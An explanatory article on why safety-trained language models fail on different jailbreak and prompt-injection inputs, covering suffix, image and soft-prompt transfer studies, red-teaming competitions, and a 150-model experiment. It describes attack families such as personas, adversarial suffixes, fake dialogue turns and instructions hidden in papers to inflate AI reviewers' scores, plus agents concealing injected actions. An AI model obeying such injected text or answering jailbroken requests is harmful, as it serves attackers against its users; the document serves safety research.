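# Why Safety-Trained Language Models Fail on Different Inputs from One Another

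## What does it mean for two safety-trained models to fail on different inputs?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or defrauding a pensioner. The training usually works, but people keep finding ways around it. A wording that gets one model to answer often doesn't work on another, even when both reliably refuse the request when it is stated plainly.

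What we can conclude from a safety test depends on why models fail on different inputs. If all models failed on the same inputs, the cause would probably be something they share, such as similar training data or methods, and a weakness found in one might be shared by the rest. If each model failed on different inputs, testing one would be of little use in predicting how another fails, and "learning to refuse" might involve different internal changes in each network.

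### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant or refuse requests. Pretraining is most of the work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days to become a finished base model and about nine more for everything afterwards.

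The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Most examples teach ordinary helpfulness, while some pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's training recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage and 150,000 pairs of answers for the one after it.

Preference optimisation trains the model on those pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then reward the language model for answers that this second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In safety training, the better answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal. *How I Aligned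 Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, sampled three answers to each harmful prompt from the model being trained and formed a pair whenever they included both a refusal and an unsafe reply.

Safety training here means whatever part of these later stages teaches refusal. It has a large effect early on. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on a standard set of harmful requests at successive stages of training. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, which fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO raised the rate somewhat, and it was 3.9% in the finished model, after a last round of reinforcement learning.

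A model can refuse part of a request and answer the rest. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for giving whatever part of an answer is safe. Most research on differences between models still sorts responses into refusals and non-refusals, although a non-refusal is not always a harmful answer.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that wraps a harmful request so that a safety-trained model answers it. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, list several families of them, and the ones that matter here are easy to describe:

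- Personas and fiction present the request as part of a role the model is to play or a story it is to write.
- Encodings put the request into a form that safety training rarely covered, such as unusual spelling or a language with little text online.
- Adversarial suffixes are strings, usually meaningless to people, that a search program finds and adds to the end of the request.
- Altered images work on models that accept pictures: a program changes the pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model answers.

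Many personas and stories are attack templates, which someone can write once and reuse with different harmful requests. The usual measure of any of these methods is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under the attack.

### The same average, different failures

Attack success rates and the overall failure rates that safety benchmarks report are averages, so two models can have the same rate and fail on quite different inputs. Suppose a tester gives two models the same six jailbreak prompts many times and records how often each model does not refuse.

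| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A benchmark that reported only the bottom row would rate the models equally safe. But an attacker who found that prompts 1 and 2 work on model A would have little success with them on model B.

Each column of six rates is a model's vulnerability profile, its non-refusal rate on each prompt in a fixed set. The standard way to compare two profiles is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the rates rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when one model's rates tend to be high where the other's are low. The correlation for models A and B is about −0.49. It would be lower without prompts 5 and 6, on which the models agree.

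Real profiles are much longer. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 3,212 jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each from every model.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens, and a sampling seed fixes the random draws.

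In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often a model's response to the same request changes with the sampling settings. Larsen gave four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 plainly harmful requests, each under 20 settings (four temperatures and five seeds). Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18 to 28% of the requests. Some of these changes were only between refusals and partial answers. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average over the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%. The changes were concentrated where the rules are vague. Labels changed constantly on requests for copyrighted text but hardly ever on requests about self-harm.

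For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases, three responses in 95.1% and ten in 97.8%. Matching the majority label is easier than estimating how often a model answers a request, since a model that answers 5% of the time and one that answers 45% of the time both count as refusing. Profiles require the rate itself. If the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from 20 responses still has a standard error of about 0.11.

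The judging model's labels can also be inconsistent. At temperature zero, where a model should repeat itself, Larsen found 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response five times. For nine of those requests, the judging model did not give all five responses the same label.

Rare answers also become likely over enough tries. If a model answers a request with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one answer in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. They saw something like this with Llama 2, an older model known for refusing a lot. In their baseline run, it answered none of 50 plain harmful requests. When they sent each request 100 times, still with no jailbreak, their stricter judge found at least one unsafe answer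 for half of the requests. An attack success rate that counts any hit among many tries therefore differs from a non-refusal rate, and is often much higher.

When two models are each given a prompt only once, chance can't be distinguished from a real difference between them. If a model answers a prompt half the time, two identical copies of it will disagree on that prompt in half of such trials. A careless experimenter would record each disagreement as a failure specific to one copy.

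### Taking the noise out of a correlation

More samples reduce the noise but don't eliminate it, and the remaining noise pulls the correlation between two profiles towards zero. Psychologists are familiar with this effect from studies in which people repeat a task a limited number of times. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) gives an example with realistic noise in which a true correlation of 0.78 appears as 0.33 in the data.

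Charles Spearman published a remedy in 1904. It needs the reliability of each set of measurements, which Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, defines as the share of the observed variation that does not come from measurement error. The correction is then

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose two models' failure profiles correlate at 0.72 and each profile has a reliability of 0.90. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives 0.72 ÷ 0.90 = 0.80. Noise accounts for the drop from 0.80 to 0.72, and the gap between 0.80 and 1 is the estimate of how much the two models really differ in where they fail.

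Chang and colleagues estimated reliability by computing each model's profile once from its odd-numbered responses and once from its even-numbered ones, then correlating the two profiles. Profiles based on half the data are noisier, which lowers the correlation. The formula 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the halves, corrects for this and raises 0.82 to 0.90.

Their experiment includes a good test of the method. They repeated the safety training of twelve models from the same base models and with the same seeds, changing only how the computation was spread over the processors. Each original and its repeat should therefore have practically the same profile. The corrected correlation was 0.9999, consistent with this expectation, whereas the raw correlation of 0.945 would have suggested a small but real difference.

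The correction becomes erratic when reliability is low. In a simulation by Rouder and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.80, corrected values ran from 0.38 to 1.72, although no real correlation can exceed 1. Corrected and uncorrected figures are also not directly comparable, so a raw 0.77 from one study and a corrected 0.77 from another do not describe the same degree of agreement.

The correction also doesn't remove errors that repeat. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks in rarely used languages by checking whether the response lacked stock refusal phrases, and got a success rate of 96.0%. When a judge scored the answers by their content, the rate was 2.7%. Of the 50 final responses they examined from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. If two models both did this, the refusal-phrase check would make them appear to share a weakness, and resampling would not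 reveal the mistake.

### Three reasons an attack may not carry over

Much of the evidence on differences between models comes from transfer experiments, in which researchers find an attack on a source model, try it on a target model, and count how often it still works. An attack can fail to transfer for three quite different reasons.

An attack that works on one model may fail on another because the second model resists nearly all attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 and on Vicuna, an early open chat model of the same size. By the content-reading judge, the attacks succeeded on average 47% of the time against Vicuna and 10% against Llama 2, and none did better against Llama 2. One attack, which uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate prompts, succeeded 64% of the time against Vicuna and never against Llama 2. The attacks that search for a wording ran a new search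 for each model, so Llama 2 resisted even inputs made for it. Most attacks carried over from Vicuna to Llama 2 would fail, which would show that Llama 2 is harder to break but not whether it fails on different inputs.

An attack may also fail on the target because it was weak even on the source. Suppose it draws an answer one time in ten. A researcher who tries it ten times on the source has about a 65% chance of seeing it work at least once and recording it as a success. One try on the target will then fail nine times in ten, even if the target is an exact copy of the source. To guard against this, Angell and colleagues score ten responses per prompt and record both the highest harmfulness score, which they call the jailbreak's success, and the average score, which they call its strength. The survey *SoK* (2026) uses a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the success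 rate on the source. An attack that works 10% of the time on both models has a ratio of 1, so its low success rate on the target isn't counted as a failure to transfer.

The remaining possibility is that the attack works reliably on its source model, and the target model can also be broken, but only by other inputs. Prompts 1 and 3 in the table are an example. Only this case is a model-specific failure, meaning that a model fails on an input that comparable models refuse. The opposite is a shared failure.

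Profiles help to tell these cases apart, because Pearson's correlation ignores a constant difference in level. If model B's refusal rate were exactly 0.3 higher than model A's on every prompt, their averages would differ by 0.3 but their correlation would still be 1. This stops working when a model refuses almost everything, because its non-refusal rates are nearly all close to zero and the little variation left is mostly noise. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues set a rule in advance that each of their first twelve models must have an average non-refusal rate between 0.1 and 0.9 and a reliability of at least 0.7.

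In a transfer experiment, researchers can mistake a more robust model for one with different weaknesses unless they at least test attacks in both directions. If attacks found on model A fail on model B, but attacks found on B succeed on A, B is probably just more robust. If strong attacks found on each model fail on the other, the two very likely have different weaknesses.

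## Do attacks found on one model work on others?

Much of the belief that jailbreaks transfer between models comes from one set of experiments, reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a program that generates adversarial suffixes automatically. The program requires a model with public weights, which it uses to estimate how changes to the suffix would affect the reply. It keeps changes that make the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request. Each suffix had to work for 25 different harmful requests and on at least two models.

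The source models were small and open. They were two sizes of Vicuna and, for one of the suffixes, also two sizes of Guanaco, another chat model. Zou and colleagues then added the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent them to commercial models whose weights they did not have. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered.

| Suffix | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
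|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two found on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

In the bottom row, a request counts as answered if any of four suffixes worked (the fourth was the other three strung together), so the row overstates what a single suffix could do. The PaLM 2 column is also inflated, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

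Still, a suffix that worked on a third of requests to GPT-4, and was found without access to GPT-4's internals, was a striking result. But "universal" was too strong a word, because the same table shows that Claude 2 complied with almost none of the requests and that the Vicuna suffixes had little effect on Claude 1. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were the most vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. If that is right, the suffixes carried over because the models had some of their training in common.

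Running the search too long also made the suffixes transfer less well. Over the first half of a run, success on the commercial models rose as the suffix improved on its source models. Over the second half, success on the commercial models began to fall, although the suffix was still improving slightly on the source models. The later steps probably fitted the suffix to details of the source models that other models lack.

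### A test on 13 open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the same method on a wider range of targets. They took three sets of source models from the earlier work, ran the search three times for each set, and applied the suffixes to 13 open models. They measured the gain, which is the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer with the suffix minus the percentage without it. They used a separate classifier to judge the answers by their content, whereas Zou and colleagues had matched strings.

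The suffixes produced no average gain in attack success on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B Chat and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had been trained with preference optimisation. They worked to some extent on Guanaco 7B and MPT-7B-Chat, which had not been trained this way. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the earlier success against GPT-3.5, but had little success against GPT-4.

They then ran the search directly on six preference-optimised models to see whether the suffixes it found would work on others like them. None of the suffixes did so consistently. Even within the Llama 2 Chat family, suffixes found on the 7-billion-parameter model did not work reliably on the 13-billion-parameter one, or vice versa.

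The suffixes worked too rarely to show whether the two Llamas have different weaknesses. On the 13B model, suffixes made for that model produced an average gain of only 4 percentage points, or one of the 25 test requests. Two of the three drew no harmful answers from it, even though the search for them took up to 24 hours.

When suffixes found on Vicuna fail on Llama 2, that doesn't show the two models have different weaknesses, because Llama 2 resists nearly all attacks. So the results don't show whether an attack failed because it was specific to one model, because the target was robust, or because the attack was weak. Testing suffixes from robust models on weaker ones would have helped, but the search on robust models produced too few reliable suffixes.

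The study does refute the claim that this method reliably yields suffixes that work everywhere. Repeating the same search on the same source model gave suffixes of very different strength, so a single successful transfer may partly reflect a lucky run. Meade and colleagues ask researchers to state how many runs they made, which seems a reasonable minimum.

### Images that break only the model they were made for

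Altered images are better for testing whether attacks transfer between models, because they almost always work on the model they were made on. In a typical vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small network called the connector converts these into vectors the language model can take as input, and the language model writes the reply.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested image attacks on more than 40 vision-language models. They first made images to attack 30 of the models, one model at a time. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, and this took about as long whether or not the underlying language model had been safety-trained. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder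 or the same language model.

Images made to attack eight models at once got past the safety training of all eight, even on requests that weren't used to make the images. Making them took about as many steps as making an image to attack a single model. They still had no effect on models outside the group.

The image results are much stronger evidence for model-specific failures than the suffix results. The images worked well on the models they were made for, and the models were about equally easy to break with an image made for them, so neither weak attacks nor robust targets explain why the images failed on other models.

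Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for pairs of models so alike that an image would have to carry over. They found partial transfer in two settings:

- Four models started from identical weights, and three of them trained on extra data. An image made for the first raised the other three from about 15% to between 40 and 60% on a score for how harmful and useful the answers were. On the first model itself the score was about 87.5%.
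- One model continued training on the same data. An image made after one pass through the data still had some effect a quarter or half a pass later. After three passes the score was only about 40%, against roughly 30% with no attack.

Attacks did not transfer between a third pair of models, which also started from identical weights. One of the two had an additional first stage of training that changed only the connector, and this was enough to stop images made against the other model from working on it. But images made against eight near-copies of a target broke the target almost completely, except when the target was the model with the additional stage.

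Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks transfer poorly because there are so many possible images. The number of possible 20-token suffixes has about a hundred digits, while the number of possible images at the size they used has nearly two million digits. With that many to choose from, a search can easily find an image that breaks eight models but not a ninth. This would also explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one.

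It is less clear how much this has to do with refusal. Developers often accidentally undo part of a language model's safety training when they add vision to it, and these models gave some harmful answers even without an attack. The differences may lie mostly in how pictures enter the language model.

### Shared inputs and private coordinates

Text attacks sometimes transferred between models in 2023, but image attacks almost never did a year later. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by where an attack acts. A data-space attack changes the input, which every model reads. A representation-space attack changes the vectors inside one model, and another model may arrange the same information differently.

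For example, suppose networks A and B each store an input as two numbers before producing an output. For one input, A stores (3, 5) and outputs the first number. B always stores the same numbers in reverse order, here (5, 3), and outputs the second number, so both networks output 3, and their outputs match on every other input too. If an attacker changes the input so that A stores (4, 5), B will store (5, 4), and both outputs rise to 4. But if the attacker instead adds 1 directly to the first stored number in each network, A outputs 4, while B stores (6, 3) and still outputs 3.

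The general version replaces the swap with any invertible matrix *Q*. Let the first network compute

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

where *φ*(*x*) is the internal vector for input *x* and *w* is the list of weights that turns it into an output. The second network stores *Q*⁻¹*φ*(*x*) and reads it out with *Q*ᵀ*w*. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input, including every attack on the input. Adding a vector *δ* to the internal representation, however, changes the first output by *w* · *δ* and the second by *w* · *Qδ*.

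If *Q* is a random rotation or reflection, and *δ* is the most damaging vector of its length for the first network, *δ* is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and its effect there averages zero. The typical size of that effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first network, is about √(2/(π*H*)), where *H* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a 7-billion-parameter language model, this is about 1.2%.

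The proof that data-space attacks transfer perfectly assumes that the two networks compute exactly the same function. Real models don't, and only experiments can show how closely they agree on jailbreak prompts. Gupta and colleagues also accept that real networks differ by more than a rotation. The argument is therefore useful mainly for showing that two models could behave identically on every input and still share no attacks on their internal vectors.

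The first experiment used ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Changes to an image's pixels fooled the other classifiers about as often as the one they were made for, or slightly less often. Changes to the vectors at an inner layer worked equally well on the classifier they were made for but mostly failed on the others. They occasionally transferred when made at the earliest layer, where the networks have had the least chance to diverge.

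The language-model experiments used soft prompts, vectors placed directly in front of the request's own vectors that need not correspond to any word. Soft prompts were made for eight models, and each was tried on other models with the same vector length. Almost none increased harmful answers in another model. However, results varied widely between repeats even on the model a soft prompt was made for, so some of these failures may come from weak attacks.

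In the next test, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, producing 13 closely related models. The soft prompts were as erratic as in the previous test, but many that worked on one copy worked equally well on the others. The copies' internal vectors pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), compared with below 0.05 for models from different developers.

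Image attacks are hard to fit into this explanation, because a picture is an input and every vision-language model reads the same pixels, so one might expect image attacks to behave like text attacks. Gupta and colleagues answer that the language model receives a picture as a set of vectors from the connector, and each connector produces these vectors in its own way. This answer could be an after-the-fact excuse, but it leads to predictions, and they tested two of them.

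The first prediction is that text attacks should transfer between the same kind of vision-language models for which image attacks had failed to transfer. The researchers made suffixes against two such models at a time and tried them, without images, on 14 others from the same collection. Some suffixes worked on up to 100% of requests to a model they were not made for, and transfer was stronger between models that contained the same language model. The second prediction is that an attack should transfer better if it bypasses the connector. The researchers altered the connector's output vectors, optimising them against the language model alone, and these attacks worked on other models.

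Both results fit the explanation well, at least for models with a separate connector, the only kind tested. But the explanation doesn't predict which text attacks will transfer. A single suffix's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across the models it was not made for.

### Public competitions on frontier models

The experiments so far used small models with public weights. For the largest commercial models, most evidence on transfer comes from competitions in which people write attacks by hand. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run two large competitions with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers.

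Many of the attacks in these competitions are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Obeying a hidden instruction is a somewhat different failure from answering a request that should have been refused, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

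*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the competition held in March and April 2025, which included both kinds of attack. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and over 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The organisers also tried attacks from one model on the others. Attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and weaker models were vulnerable to attacks found on nearly any other model. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, had similar weaknesses.

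Most of the successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and one task, but a minority worked widely with small changes. One attack template succeeded on 45 to 58% of the tasks with three of Google's Gemini models, and on 33% with models from Cohere and Meta.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 2,679 successful injections from the later competition and reran them on 15 models, including the ones they had originally beaten. The 44 injections that had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded on every other model, 44 to 81% of the time depending on the model. Injections that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded 0% of the time on Opus and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25 to 64% on more vulnerable models.

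This one-way pattern suggests a difference in robustness, and the repeat runs support this. When injections found on the Claude and GPT models were rerun on the same model, they worked at least half the time but not always. A rate of 44 to 81% on other models is therefore not far from what we would expect if those models fully shared the weakness.

These figures call for caution, partly because they come from only forty-four attacks. Contestants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which favours attacks that work on several models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done, so some attacks counted as failures on a new model may have got it to do the harmful thing and then mention it.

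Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, avoided the problem of adaptation by giving six models the same 630 injections, built from fixed parts. Each injection was designed to make a web-browsing agent click a button or link. GPT-5 clicked in 13% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. An average of 82.5% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

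These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. Overall, 20% of the injections worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7. If its failures were unrelated to GPT-5's, about 20% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 would also have worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but 90% did.

The low figure for DeepSeek-R1 is mostly due to the difference in how many injections worked on each model. About 270 worked on DeepSeek-R1 and only about 80 on GPT-5, so at most 30% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could also have worked on GPT-5, even if the two models shared every one of GPT-5's failures. Averaged over the five other models, the highest possible figure is about 50%, and unrelated failures would give about 21%. The observed figure of 39.1% is closer to the maximum, so the models' failures overlap a good deal more than they differ. Korgul and colleagues describe the strongest model's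 failures as roughly a subset of the weaker models' failures.

Some of this overlap has little to do with the wording of the injections. Injections that used buttons worked more than three times as often as those that used links, and any such tendency the models share will make their failures look alike. But the models differed in which kinds of persuasion worked best. Claims that other people had already done the same thing worked most often on GPT-5, and appeals to authority worked most often on DeepSeek-R1.

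Leading models also differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four of these models. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. An attack found on either of the weaker models would therefore probably fail on the stronger two, even if all four had learned to refuse in much the same way.

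### Which kinds of attack models share

Attacks that alter a model's internal vectors or its input images are the least transferable. They work across models descended from the same weights, but rarely on others. Adversarial suffixes are moderately transferable. They can work on other models because they are text, but a program has fitted them to particular source models, and the results on others are unpredictable.

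The attacks that most often work on more than one model use text that would mean something to a person or that imitates the structure of a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of injections, and fake messages and fake formatting were among the kinds that transferred best, at around 30%. One group of 63 nearly identical injections, which presented the task as a simulation with its own controls, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

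*CounterSteer* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, found something similar with attacks from a different contest. Contestants had tuned many of these attacks to get past particular defences, and those mostly failed on a different model. Attacks that imitated the conversation format, for example with fake turns of dialogue, succeeded 10 to 30% of the time. They made up at least 90% of successes on each of two unrelated models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. 62 attacks worked on both models, far more than chance would produce.

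Whether an attack carries over also depends on the target model's prompt. In the same study, removing two short warnings against injected instructions from the prompt raised the share of attacks that carried over from 7.0% to 25.4%. An attack can therefore fail on a new model because of a few lines in its prompt, even if both models learned to refuse in the same way.

Attacks written in readable text do not always work on other models either. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested instructions hidden in scientific papers to make AI reviewers score the papers more highly. Blunt commands that worked very well on a DeepSeek reviewer raised the scores GPT-5 gave by only 0.15 points. Instructions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which relied more on role-play, raised them by 1.04 points and had the largest average effect across models. The study's explanation is that well-trained models recognise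 the stock phrases of an open command but find less to recognise in a role that suits the task.

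## Do two models trained in the same way fail on the same inputs?

The models in most transfer experiments differ in architecture, pretraining data and safety training all at once. When an attack made for Vicuna fails on Llama 2, any of these differences could be the reason, and so could chance, because training a network involves random choices. Finding out how much chance contributes requires training several models in the same way and comparing where they fail. Chang and colleagues did this with 150 small models.

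Two models trained in the same way were found to fail on most of the same inputs, but to differ on many others. Nearly all of the difference arises during pretraining, before either model has learned to refuse anything.

### The experiment

Pretraining many models is expensive, so the researchers started from existing ones in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a collection for studying how well small experiments predict which pretraining data will work best in larger ones. The collection covers 25 data recipes, each consisting of a source dataset and the choices about how to filter it, remove duplicates and mix it with other data. For each recipe, it includes three models with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The three differ only in their pretraining seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

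Chang and colleagues made two safety-trained versions of each of these 75 base models, for a total of 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. They trained both versions with the first two stages of a published procedure called Tülu 3. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on about 866,000 examples, 110,800 of them from safety datasets, and the second was DPO on about 378,000 pairs of answers. They left out the next stage, reinforcement learning, which adds no safety data. The two versions differed only in the post-training seed, which sets the order of the examples and nothing else.

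Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. About 2,000 of the prompts came from the WildJailbreak dataset. The other 1,212 came from the HarmBench benchmark, and each combined one of 91 attack templates with one of 300 harmful requests. The researchers had removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the training data. The language model WildGuard judged whether each response was a refusal. A model's vulnerability profile is its set of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one for each prompt.

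### Same data, different failures

The table gives the average correlation between two models' profiles, corrected for sampling noise, and the range over individual pairs.

| What the two models share | Pairs | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 75 | 0.984 | 0.966 to 0.994 |
| Data recipe only | 300 | 0.811 | 0.716 to 0.857 |
| Neither | 10,800 | 0.779 | 0.456 to 0.863 |

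Every pair with a shared pretraining run agreed more closely than every pair without one. Among pairs from different runs, training on the same data made little difference to agreement. The three averages came out in this order in all 25 recipes.

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. In a plan fixed before the experiment, Chang and colleagues had predicted that changing the recipe would matter at least as much as changing the run.

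One exception was a recipe that kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier had rated most educational. Its models correlated with those of other recipes at only 0.647, so the data can matter a lot if it is unusual enough. All 25 recipes draw on five groups of source datasets, mostly text from the web. Two companies' private training data may well differ more than most of these recipes do.

### How much each stage contributes

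The three correlations can be used to roughly estimate how much each stage of training contributes to which inputs a model fails on. Chang and colleagues do not report the percentages in this estimate, which are inferred from the published figures.

Take a model's non-refusal rate on a prompt and subtract the model's average over all prompts. Suppose that the remainder is a sum of four parts:

deviation = common part + recipe part + run part + seed part

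All 150 models share the common part. The six models of one data recipe share a recipe part, and the two models built on one pretraining run share a run part. Each model has its own seed part. Sampling noise does not appear, because the correction has removed it.

Suppose also that the parts are unrelated to one another, and that each kind of part has the same variance in every model. Call these variances *C*, *D*, *R* and *S*, in the order of the equation, and their sum *V*. Two models' rates can vary together only through the parts that both models have, so their covariance is the variance of those parts. Dividing it by *V* gives their correlation:

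- models with different recipes: *C* ÷ *V* = 0.779
- models with the same recipe but different runs: (*C* + *D*) ÷ *V* = 0.811
- models with the same run: (*C* + *D* + *R*) ÷ *V* = 0.984

Subtracting each line from the next gives *D* ÷ *V* = 0.032 and *R* ÷ *V* = 0.173, which leaves *S* ÷ *V* = 0.016. About 78% of the reliable variation between prompts is therefore shared by all the models, 3% comes from the data recipe, 17% from the pretraining run and 2% from the post-training seed.

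Chang and colleagues split the variance in a similar way to work out how many models a comparison needs. They attribute 0.162 of the variance of a single model's profile to the pretraining run, 0.015 to the post-training seed and 0.064 to sampling. Leaving out sampling and rescaling the rest again gives 17% for the pretraining run and 2% for the post-training seed. Both calculations start from the same correlations, so their agreement supports the arithmetic but not the assumptions.

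The assumptions are only approximately true. The recipe of highly educational documents clearly has a larger recipe part than the other recipes. Non-refusal rates must also stay between 0 and 1, so a pretraining run can't make a prompt more effective if it already works every time.

The 78% partly reflects the prompts, because some jailbreaks are stronger than others. But it also reflects everything else the 150 models share, such as their architecture and safety data, so it is not the share of failures common to language models in general. For comparison, Chang and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, a model of the same size with almost the same safety training but different pretraining. Its profile correlated with those of the 150 models at only 0.636 on average.

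### Strong templates make models look alike

Any two models' failures will overlap to some extent because some attack templates work on most models and others on few, and because some harmful requests are easier to refuse than others, whatever the template. To remove this overlap from results on the HarmBench prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated the average effect of every template and every request on each model, and subtracted both from the model's non-refusal rates. The remainder is the effect of pairing a particular template with a particular request, for example when a template that usually fails works for one request.

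Before the subtraction, the correlation on these prompts was 0.210 higher for models from the same run than for models that shared only a recipe. Afterward, the gap was 0.525. Models from the same run still correlated at 0.946, but the correlation fell to 0.421 for models that shared only a recipe and to 0.365 for models with different recipes.

The gap grows because the subtraction removes variation that most models share and leaves the variation on which they differ. Suppose a profile has a variance of 10 units. Six come from average template and request effects, which are identical in all models. The other four come from particular pairings of template and request, and models from different runs share only 1.6 of these. Models from the same run share all 10 units, so they correlate at 1. Models from different runs correlate at 7.6 ÷ 10 = 0.76, a gap of 0.24. After the six common units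 are removed, models from different runs correlate at 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.40, and the gap is 0.60. The runs still differ by 2.4 units, but the total has fallen from 10 units to 4.

Two models trained in the same way are much more similar in which templates generally work against them than in which template works for which request. Their template rankings still differ somewhat. After correction for noise, the rank correlation between two models' orderings of the 91 templates was 0.980 when the models shared a training run and 0.741 when they shared only a training recipe.

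### Repeating a run from the same seed

Two pretraining runs of one recipe differ only in their seed, so the seed might determine where a model fails. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed, on their own hardware. Both repeats had the same starting weights as the original and read the data in the same order.

The original and its two repeats, which used the same seed, had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models trained with the same recipe but different seeds. Two models with a shared run correlate at about 0.985, so keeping the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between different seeds and a shared run.

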